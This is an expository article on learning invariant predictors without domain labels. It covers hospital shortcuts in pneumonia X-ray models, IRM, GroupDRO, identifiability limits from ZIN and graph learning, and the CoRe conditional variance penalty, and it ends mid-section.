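# Learning invariant predictors when the domain label is missing

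## What is a domain, and what is lost when its label is missing?

In machine learning and statistics, invariant prediction means using data from several sources to find a rule for predicting a label that still works at a source that contributed no data. Each source is a domain, the condition under which an example was produced, such as a particular hospital, camera or place. Most methods compare domains, so they need to know which domain each training example came from. That information is often missing, and a smaller literature studies what can replace it.

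In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays pooled from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested it on new patients from those two hospitals and on a third collection from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.931 on the new patients from the training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana patients.

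At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the training images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of test images from these two sites, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. This does not prove that the pneumonia model uses the hospital, a caution that the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) repeats for newer models. Zech and colleagues therefore varied the link between hospital and pneumonia directly. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept pneumonia at 5% overall while changing how unevenly the cases were split between the two. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and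 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its numbers are rough, but the gap between its AUC and the internal one is too large to be noise.

Better networks still have this problem. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested six pathology foundation models (large pretrained networks whose outputs serve as features for other classifiers) while strengthening the correlation between medical centre and diagnosis in the training slides. Accuracy fell in most settings on test slides where centre and diagnosis were uncorrelated. ComBat, a standard statistical correction that uses the centre label, lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 configurations.

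### Core features, style features and a small causal graph

X denotes the image, Y the label and D the domain. Core features, C, are aspects of the image whose relation to the label is stable across domains, such as the shadow that pneumonia leaves on the lung. Style features, S, are those whose relation to the label can change, such as the token, the contrast and the compression. Many papers call core features "invariant" and style features "spurious".

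```
D ─────► Δ
│        │
▼        ▼
Y ─────► S
│        │
▼        ▼
C ─────► X
```

An arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Giving each variable an equation turns the graph into a structural causal model:

$$Y \leftarrow k_Y(D,\varepsilon_Y),\quad C \leftarrow k_C(Y,\varepsilon_C),\quad S \leftarrow k_S(Y,\varepsilon_S)+\Delta,\quad X \leftarrow k_X(C,S)$$

The ε terms are independent noise. Each equation describes how a value is produced, so one equation can change while the others stay the same. Such a change is an intervention, which differs from selecting data. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes fall mostly in certain seasons, which have their own rainfall. Switching it on for ten minutes regardless of the season removes the link between sprinkler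 and season, so the pavement may be more or less slippery than on those days.

Δ is a style intervention, an outside shift in the style features, such as one caused by a new scanner with harsher contrast. It can be unintentional, and it usually goes unrecorded. The domain D is a confounder of Y and S, a common cause that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, a hospital influences both who is sick and what the token looks like. Y can also affect S. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so illness altered the style.

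### Why the label comes before the image

In this graph, the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls this anticausal prediction. In the paper's example of a handwritten digit, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the pixels. The paper assumes that a change in the mechanism P(X | Y) gives no reason to expect a change in the label frequencies P(Y), or vice versa. But a classifier needs P(Y | X), which depends on both by Bayes' rule.

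A feature can therefore be stable in one sense but not in another. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others, in every hospital. Among patients with the shadow, the share with pneumonia would be about 82% at Mount Sinai's prevalence and 10% at NIH's. The distribution of the core feature C given the label Y is the same at both hospitals, but the distribution of Y given C is very different. The two kinds of stability coincide when label frequencies are equal across domains, or when the core features fully determine the label. Otherwise, it matters which kind a method assumes.

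Not everyone draws the causal arrow this way. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which one student argues that most image labels are human annotations. The annotator looks at the pixels and then writes the label, so the pixels cause the label, and P(Y | X) should stay the same wherever annotators work alike. The other student replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy rather than from the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) likewise allows for both kinds of target. The pneumonia labels are annotations in that they came from radiologists' written reports, but the Mount Sinai labelling counted reports that merely raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other sites. P(Y | X) could therefore shift between sites even though the labels are annotations.

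### From the worst case to an invariance condition

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples together. This is the pooled estimator, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). The robust aim is to minimize the worst risk over a set of distributions:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f), \qquad R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and an environment e is a body of data that a method treats as one domain. The set includes environments that have yet to occur, and the result depends heavily on which environments it contains. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) notes that guarding against every distribution near the training one can produce overly pessimistic models, because it means guarding against implausible cases. For invariant prediction, the relevant set contains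 the distributions that style interventions can generate. If those interventions can be large, any reliance on S is risky.

Nobody can compute a maximum over unseen hospitals, so the methods rely on a condition that can be tested in the training environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) give one for tabular data in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Given all the direct causes of Y, the distribution of Y is the same in every environment, as long as no intervention acts on Y itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests whether each subset of the recorded variables has a constant relation to Y across environments, and keeps only the variables common to all subsets that pass. The analyst needs to know how the data divide into environments, but not what the interventions were or which variables they affected. The method is conservative. If the environments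 are all alike, even the empty subset passes and the method returns no variables. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* that it often returns the empty set. The method is even less suited to images, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables and individual pixels do not cause a diagnosis such as pneumonia.

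Arjovsky and colleagues therefore moved the condition from recorded variables to a learned representation Φ(X). For all environments e and e′, and every value h that occurs in both, they require

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\, e'].$$

In the hospital case: collect all the images that Φ maps to the same value, and the share of sick patients among them should be equal everywhere. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches for a Φ on which one classifier w is simultaneously the best available in every environment. Solving that exactly means solving an optimization inside an optimization, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

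$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The gradient shows whether scaling all predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment e. If it would, the shared classifier is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive. The ordinary risk term is still needed because a representation that maps every image to the same value can satisfy the invariance condition while predicting nothing useful. The weight λ sets the balance between the risk term and the penalty.

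Learning an invariant predictor is hard even with environment labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that IRM's guarantee requires restrictive assumptions, such as linear data generation and many environments. They also cite a careful benchmark of image classification in which neither IRM nor competing methods consistently beat ERM.

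### GroupDRO and the Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues use labels differently. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), takes triplets (x, y, g), where g names the group of each training example, and minimizes the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

This protects against every mixture of the groups, since the worst mixture puts all its weight on one of them. The model does not need g at test time. In their applications, though, a group is a combination of label and style feature, so somebody must have identified and annotated the style feature, which is more than a domain label requires.

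Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test the method. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues stress that a validation set split off from real training data would be just as skewed as that data, which would make tuning harder.

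On Waterbirds, an ERM network reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. GroupDRO with standard settings reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label and gender as the style feature, GroupDRO did no better than ERM's 41.1%. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which brings the worst group's training loss as close to zero as the average loss and leaves GroupDRO almost nothing to minimize. GroupDRO got the full benefit of the group labels only when a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights kept the network from memorizing the rare groups. Its worst-group accuracy then rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ERM with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%.

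### What pooling removes

A small regression from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what goes missing. Let X₁ be noise with variance σ², let Y be X₁ plus more noise of variance σ², and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The best linear prediction from both variables is

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

In an environment with σ² = 10 the weight on X₂ is about 0.91, and with σ² = 20 it is about 0.95. Regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in both. This difference in stability between environments is the only evidence about which relation to trust. If the two datasets are merged, each regression gives a single coefficient, with nothing to compare it to. The pooled fit then favours X₂, which predicts better on average, but its error can grow without limit if someone intervenes on X₂. More generally,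 Wu and colleagues state that the pooled relation between features and label is a weighted average of the relations in the individual environments, and that it matches all of them only if the features are invariant.

ColoredMNIST, also by Arjovsky and colleagues, turns this into an image task using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get label 1, and then a random 25% of labels are flipped, so the shape of the digit can predict the label with at most 75% accuracy. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. If we pool the training environments in equal parts, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy and shape with 75%, so any learner that minimizes training error ought to pick colour. We have to keep the environments separate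 to see that colour's accuracy changes between them while shape's stays at 75%.

ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. IRM, which used the environment labels, scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, not far below the 73.0% that a network reached at test on greyscale images. Minimizing the worst loss over the two training environments would not have been enough, because in any mixture of them colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time, compared with 10% at test. GroupDRO avoids this problem on Waterbirds because its four groups can be mixed to give any correlation between bird and background, including a reversed one.

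Pooling data without domain labels hampers testing as well as training, because no domain can be deliberately held out. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) examined a system that grades liver scarring on 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. For cirrhosis on one scanner, a model built on measurements of shape and texture had an AUC of 0.726 when that scanner's patients also appeared in training. When the scanner was held out, the AUC was 0.171, far worse than guessing. While investigating the gap, they found a processing error that had left the image of the liver empty in 115 of the 460 examinations. They could run the held-out test only because the dataset recorded which scanner made each image.

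### Why the label is missing

Creager and colleagues give the usual reasons why domain labels are missing. The labels may be hard to obtain, or privacy rules may forbid their release. There may also be plenty of metadata, such as device, department and hospital, but no way to tell which way of dividing the data matters.

The pneumonia study ran into that last situation. Zech and colleagues knew which hospital every image came from, but that label did not capture a difference between departments within Mount Sinai. A network could perfectly separate the hospital's inpatient scans from its emergency-department scans, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers worked out only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. *AI for radiographic COVID-19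 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar problem with COVID-19 models, which lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from new hospital systems, even when the training data came from a single region. The study calls for routine reporting of hospital and preprocessing details.

Splitting the pooled data afterwards does not by itself make up for the missing domain label. Two random halves follow the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which features are stable across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one hopes to find. Pooled images and labels alone cannot in general identify the stable features, so any replacement for the domain label has to use outside knowledge, such as the fact that two scans belong to the same patient.

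## Can pooled inputs and labels alone reveal which features are invariant?

Pooled inputs and labels alone cannot reveal which features are invariant. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a small example that has a binary label Y and two binary features, X₁ and X₂. Two environments each contribute half of the data.

### Two processes that produce the same data

Suppose first that X₁ is the core feature. X₁ is a fair coin flip, and Y copies X₁ with probability 0.75 and takes the opposite value otherwise. X₂ then copies Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, so X₂ is the style feature.

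With the roles swapped, a fair coin sets X₂, and Y copies X₂ with probability 0.85 in both environments. X₁ copies Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

Within an environment, whether X₁ matches the label and whether X₂ matches it are independent events, so their probabilities multiply. Pooling the two environments averages the match rate that changes and leaves the other alone. If X₁ is core, its rate is 0.75 throughout and the rate for X₂ averages 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.85. If X₂ is core, its rate is 0.85 throughout and the rate for X₁ averages 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.75. Both processes therefore give

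$$
\begin{aligned}
P(X_1 = X_2 = Y) &= 0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375\\
P(X_1 = Y \neq X_2) &= 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125\\
P(X_2 = Y \neq X_1) &= 0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125\\
P(X_1 = X_2 \neq Y) &= 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375
\end{aligned}
$$

Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability either way, so these four numbers fix the whole pooled distribution. The environments look different before pooling:

| | X₁ core, env. 1 | X₁ core, env. 2 | X₂ core, env. 1 | X₂ core, env. 2 | Pooled, either process |
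|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match Y | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ matches | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ matches | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |
| Total for X₁ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Total for X₂ | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Anyone who has the environment labels can identify the core feature from the last two rows, because it is the one whose total doesn't change across environments. Without the labels, only the final column is available, and collecting more data only makes the estimates in that column more precise.

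Searching for a good way to split the pooled data does not help either. The same examples can be split so that X₁ is stable and X₂ varies, or the other way round, and the data give no reason to prefer one split. An unrestricted search is worse, because it can make even a core feature vary. If X₁ is core and every example where it matches the label goes into one environment and the rest into another, its match rate is 100% in the first and 0% in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that core features lose their invariance whenever the split is free enough to encode the label. This result covers methods that learn a separate environment weight for each training example.

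Predictive strength doesn't reliably show which features are core. X₂ is the better predictor in both processes but is core in only one of them. Predictive strength can also fail to distinguish features in real data. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured mutual information with the label (how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label) in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, and found comparable values for features of facial expression and superficial visual features.

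### The general theorem

Theorem 1 in *ZIN* extends the example to any pooled distribution P(X, Y) generated by core features X_v and style features X_s, as long as the style features and the label have a nonzero joint distribution. There is always another candidate set of core features, X_v′, that contains at least some of the true style features. Together with its own style features X_s′ and some noise, it generates the same P(X, Y).

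The proof swaps the roles, as the example did. Take a single core feature and set X_v′ = X_s. We now need a process that produces the label from X_v′ plus independent noise. Draw a number η₁ uniformly between 0 and 1 and feed it into the inverse of the cumulative distribution of Y given X_s:

$$Y' = F^{-1}_{Y \mid X_s}(\eta_1)$$

This is the standard way to turn uniform noise into a draw from any chosen distribution, so Y′ relates to X_v′ exactly as Y relates to X_s in the pooled data. A second uniform number produces X_s′ in the same way, from the distribution of X_v given Y and X_s. Multiplying the three steps recovers the original:

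$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

If there are several core features, it is enough to swap one of them for the style features and keep the rest.

The proof constructs only a pooled distribution, without dividing the alternative process into environments. An easy way to add this division is to let the mechanism behind X_s′ differ between environments while averaging to the right distribution, as the rates 0.8 and 0.7 do in the example.

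The theorem assumes the learner has only pairs of inputs and labels, without extra information such as a patient identifier or a timestamp. It also allows any functions and any noise in the alternative process. An inverse cumulative distribution function can be very strange, and someone with grounds to rule out strange functions may be able to rule out the alternative too.

No method can be right about every process, because each process has a rival with the same pooled data. But a method whose built-in preference happens to fit the true process will still find the core features. The theorem doesn't establish how often that happens in practice. Lin and colleagues think such preferences explain why earlier methods improved results on the datasets they used, and they ask researchers to state those preferences openly.

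### ColoredMNIST and its mirror image

ColoredMNIST follows the process in which X₁ is core, where X₁ is digit shape and X₂ is colour. Lin and colleagues built a counterpart, MCOLOR, from the other process, in which colour is core. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Shape agrees with the label 80% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time at test.

They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that don't need environment labels: environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which infers environments from the errors of an ordinarily trained model, and learning from failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. The oracle is an ERM model that receives only the core feature. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

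| Method | Environment labels | ColoredMNIST, training | ColoredMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (oracle) | No | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | No | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | No | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | No | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |

ERM, EIIL and LfF each have nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected, because the pooled training data follow the same distribution. Each method learns much the same model from both datasets, and that model does well on one test set and poorly on the other. Only IRM, which has the environment labels, has a training accuracy that differs between the datasets.

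The example's arithmetic explains EIIL's collapse. The best pooled classifier follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so it errs exactly where colour and label differ. If we split the data by those errors, colour matches the label 100% of the time in one part and 0% in the other. Shape matches 75% of the time in both (0.6375 out of 0.85, and 0.1125 out of 0.15), so it looks stable whether or not it is. Creager and colleagues reported that EIIL beats invariant learning methods on ColoredMNIST without using environment labels. We see the same result here on the original dataset, with EIIL at 67.2% and IRM at 66.4%, but it depended on shape being the invariant feature.

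ERM's 80.1% on MCOLOR is no credit to ERM either. It prefers the stronger predictor, which in this case happens to be core.

A pooled learner still fails if it hedges between the two features. One such classifier predicts the common value when shape and colour agree, and otherwise follows shape with some fixed probability. With the best probability, about 0.54, its accuracy is roughly 45% on both test sets, which is worse than random guessing.

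### The same problem in graph data

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a matching result for graphs (inputs made of nodes and edges, such as molecules). Here the core feature is a part of the graph, such as a functional group in a molecule.

Their simplest model first draws a label, +1 or −1, and then builds a graph from two pieces. The core piece differs from the label with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and the style piece differs from it with probability β, which depends on the environment. In *ZIN* the core features cause the label, while here the label comes before both pieces, so the impossibility does not depend on the causal direction between the core features and the label.

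Suppose two environments both have α = 0.2, but β is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. When they are pooled equally, each piece of the input fails to match the label 20% of the time, and swapping the roles of the two pieces leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. Any algorithm that picks the right piece from the pooled data alone will therefore pick the wrong one when the roles are reversed.

Some graph methods try to make up for missing environments by generating new ones. They split each graph into an estimated core and an estimated style piece, then recombine pieces from different graphs, keeping the label that came with the estimated core. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens if the model mistakes each piece for the other. With α = 0.25 and β values of 0.1 and 0.2, the true core in the new graphs matches the label half the time, which is chance, while the true style piece still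 matches it 85% of the time, so the new data reinforce the model's mistake.

The paper then proposes two minimal assumptions. Variation sufficiency means that every style piece relates to the label differently in at least two training environments, while the core piece's relation to the label stays the same. Variation consistency means that the same piece is the stronger predictor of the label in every training environment. The paper writes this as H(C | Y) ≠ H(S | Y), where H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known. If either assumption is missing, no algorithm can find the core piece in every two-piece dataset.

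Variation consistency does not on its own resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, although Chen and colleagues say it does. If X₁ is core, X₂ varies between environments and is the stronger predictor in both (0.80 and 0.90 against 0.75). If X₂ is core, X₁ varies and X₂ is still the stronger predictor in both (0.85 against 0.80 and 0.70). Both processes satisfy both assumptions, yet they produce identical pooled data. Knowing whether core or varying features are stronger would help, but variation consistency only requires that the order stay the same across environments.

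The paper's positive theorem has further conditions, and only these could distinguish the two processes. They concern the size of the core piece and the style pieces on either side of a split. The paper's method, GALA, splits the graphs by whether an assistant model classifies each one correctly.

In the paper's experiments on three-class two-piece graphs, GALA's accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 77.3% for ERM, when the core and style strengths were 0.8 and 0.6. When they were 0.7 and 0.9, GALA scored 72.5% and ERM 42.7%. Of two methods that infer environment labels, MoleOOD did worse than ERM on all four datasets, while GIL beat ERM when the core piece was stronger and fell slightly behind it at 0.7 and 0.9. GALA's gains are large, but no two of the four datasets are mirror images, so the experiments do not include the case covered by the impossibility result, in which one pooled distribution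 has two opposite right answers.

### Restrictions that make the problem solvable

The rival process in Theorem 1 can take any form, so one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to restrict that form. *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) assumes that every variable is a linear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that each environment changes the equation of at most one variable. Each environment then produces a multivariate Gaussian distribution, and the pooled data are a mixture of Gaussians. Unlike a table of four binary probabilities, which can be split in infinitely many ways, the density of a Gaussian mixture can be split into distinct Gaussians in only one way. The pooled data therefore determine the environments' distributions, provided each intervention changes the distribution.

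Kumar and colleagues' algorithm recovers the mean, covariance and share of each component. For a fixed number of components, its running time is polynomial in the number of variables, and it needs more data when the interventions are weaker. The algorithm does not label the components, so a further step must identify which variable each intervention changed. Recovering the causal graph as far as interventions allow also requires data from the system without interventions. They test these methods in simulation and assume no hidden common causes, conditions far removed from those of image or hospital data.

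Other work applies the Gaussian approach to hidden variables. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) covers pooled domains whose hidden noise is Gaussian, with means and variances that depend on the missing domain label. *Beyond ICA* (2026) studies how to recover hidden variables from observed combinations of them, and also treats each Gaussian component as a domain. It calls the step from observed to unobserved domains "qualitatively harder". Instead of observed labels, it requires that no shift, rotation or stretching of the hidden variables maps the mixture onto itself, which rules out a symmetry much like the one between X₁ and X₂.

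Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, use a different kind of restriction. Their method, TIVA, searches the input features for ones that are statistically independent of the label but correlated with the style features, and uses them to form environments. For example, if the label and the camera both affect an image's background, and the camera is independent of the label, then features that reveal the camera meet both conditions.

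The argument assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel. Under faithfulness, a feature that is independent of the label cannot be an effect of it, and splitting on such a feature does not change the relation between the core features and the label. Faithfulness also rules out the rival process, in which the background causes the label, because anything correlated with the background, including the camera, would then normally be correlated with the label too.

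The two-feature example shows what can go wrong without it. Neither X₁ nor X₂ is independent of Y, so neither qualifies. But a new feature that records whether X₁ and X₂ disagree is independent of Y, since they disagree 32.5% of the time for either label. Splitting on this new feature would make X₁ look unstable even when it is core, because X₁ matches the label 94% of the time where the two agree and 35% where they disagree. TIVA also would not pick out the hospital token in the pneumonia data, because the token predicts the label.

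### Labels can also fall short

Several recent results show that environment labels are not always enough to identify the invariant features. In the two-feature example, if X₂ matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, the environment labels would not help distinguish X₂ from an invariant feature.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, define a separation parameter γ, which is roughly how much the average style features, given the core features, differ between environments. When γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the core features. When γ is positive and the shifts cover every style direction, the core features can be recovered. In one of their settings, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. A few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. *Bayesian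 Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise finds that differences between environments can resolve ambiguities that remain when the environments are alike.

Zhou and colleagues identify a computational obstacle as well. They construct problems with as few as two labelled environments in which exhaustive search finds the core direction from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse recovery problem that they assume to be hard. The result depends on that assumption and concerns worst cases.

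A set of features can pass the invariance test even if some of them are not causes of the label. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that if the label's direct causes pass the test, so does any larger set that adds only variables the label does not affect.

A substitute for the missing label therefore has to yield environments whose style features really differ, and it must not disturb the core features in the process. The candidates rest on quite different kinds of assumption:

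- Some observations show the same person or object, so what differs between them is style.
- Style features differ more between clusters of the data than core features do.
- An ordinarily trained model relies mainly on style features, so its mistakes show where the link between style and label breaks.
- A recorded variable, such as time or place, is related to the style features but adds nothing about the label once the core features are known.
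- The data follow a restricted statistical form. This includes the Gaussian mixtures above and the recommendation model in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026), which also needs enough variation in the observed context.
- The core features determine the label without error, as *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) assumes for graphs. Perfect prediction then gives the core features away, unless a style feature also predicts perfectly in the training data.

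## How can repeated observations of one object replace the domain label?

Two photographs of one person, taken on different days, may differ in style, such as lighting, pose and background. If they also have the same label, a predictor that gives them different outputs is probably reacting to style. Conditional variance regularization (CoRe), which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen introduced in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017), penalizes such differences in output during training. Instead of domain labels, it uses an ID variable that shows which observations are of the same person or object, and only a small fraction of the images need one. The paper's first version, *Guarding Against Adversarial Domain Shifts with Counterfactual Regularization* (2017), treats the images of one object as counterfactuals, meaning the same object under different style interventions.

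Groups like these let us identify the core feature in the two-feature example, where two opposite processes gave the same pooled data. Suppose we observe every object twice, with the same label and core feature but a fresh draw of the style feature. If X₁ is core, it never differs within a pair, while X₂ differs in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of pairs. If X₂ is core, it never differs within a pair, while X₁ differs in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of pairs. The pooled distribution is still the same in both cases, but we can tell them apart because we know which observations belong to the same object.

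### A group holds the object fixed, not the domain

CoRe's causal model is the hospital model with ID added:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Y &\leftarrow k_Y(D,\varepsilon_Y)\\
\mathrm{ID} &\leftarrow k_{\mathrm{ID}}(Y,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ID}})\\
C &\leftarrow k_C(Y,\mathrm{ID})\\
S &\leftarrow k_S(Y,\mathrm{ID},\varepsilon_S)+\Delta\\
X &\leftarrow k_X(C,S)
\end{aligned}
$$

The learner sees the image X, the label Y and sometimes the ID. The domain D, the style intervention Δ and the features C and S are hidden. The noise ε_S has the same distribution in every domain, so any change in style between domains comes through Δ. The arrow from Y to ID fits a study in which researchers first pick a class and then find people in it. If they pick the people first, the arrow points from ID to Y, and the method works just as well.

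Y and ID fully determine the core features C, so two images with the same label and ID have identical core features, and any difference between them must come from S. This is a strong assumption. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen make it for the theory and acknowledge that the real relation may be noisy.

Observations in a group must share the label as well as the ID. Suppose the task is to detect eyeglasses and one person appears both with and without them. Grouping by person alone would treat the glasses as style and penalize the model for detecting them. If each person's label never changes, the ID is enough. For a continuous label, the analyst can divide its range into bins and group by ID within each bin.

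In an ID group, the patient and diagnosis stay constant while the recording conditions vary. This makes it closer to the opposite of a domain than to a small domain, because a domain such as a hospital has roughly constant recording conditions but many patients and diagnoses.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) would not rule out style features if we used ID groups as its environments. Every group contains a single label, so the share of sick patients in it is either 0 or 1. IRM requires that share to be equal in all groups where the representation takes the same value. Sick and healthy patients could therefore never have the same value, and the representation would have to separate the training labels perfectly. It could use style features to do this and still satisfy IRM's condition. CoRe avoids this problem because it compares predictions within a group, not the relation between features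 and label across environments.

### The objective and its four variants

CoRe adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\hat\theta(\lambda) = \arg\min_\theta \; \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\right] + \lambda\, \hat V(\theta)$$

The penalty is the within-group variance, meaning how much predictions differ among examples that share both label and ID. Call the groups G₁ to G_m, and let μ̂_j be the mean prediction in group j. Then

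$$\hat V(\theta) = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_m}{m}, \qquad v_j = \underset{i \in G_j}{\text{average}}\;\left(f_\theta(x_i)-\hat\mu_j\right)^2.$$

In classification, f is usually the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Suppose five images form three groups, with logits {3, 1}, {−2, −2} and {0.5}. The first group has mean 2 and variance 1. The second has variance 0 because its two logits are equal, and the third has variance 0 because it contains a single image. The penalty is the mean of the three variances, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

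An image without an ID forms a group of its own and adds nothing to the sum, but it still counts in m. If we added 97 such images to the example, the penalty would fall from 1/3 to 1/100 even though the disagreement in the first group stayed the same. A sensible λ therefore depends on how many images share an ID with another image.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen define four versions of the penalty. It can use the logit or the loss, and it can average the groups' variances or their standard deviations. The loss versions also require the labels. The table gives the penalty in the example for both possible labels of the first group, using the logistic loss.

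| Penalty | {3, 1} has the positive label | {3, 1} has the negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the logit | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Standard deviation of the logit | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Variance of the loss | 0.006 | 0.251 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 0.044 | 0.289 |

The two losses are close together when the label is positive and both predictions are right (0.05 and 0.31), but far apart when it is negative and both are wrong (3.05 and 1.31). The loss versions are therefore mostly insensitive to disagreement among confident correct predictions. The two logit versions give the same value here only because the first group's variance is 1. With logits {4, 0}, its variance would be 4 and its standard deviation 2, so averaging variances gives more weight to the groups whose predictions differ most than averaging standard deviations does.

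As with IRM, the ordinary loss has to stay in the objective, because a constant prediction has no within-group variance. With λ = 0, or with no repeated observations, CoRe reduces to the pooled estimator. Observations of the same object contribute nothing to the variance penalty if they land in different batches, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen shuffle whole groups together and use batches of 120 images. When repeated observations are rare, many batches still contain none, which makes the optimization harder.

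### Why ridge regularization does something else

Ridge regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, also reduces differences between predictions. The law of total variance shows how it differs from CoRe:

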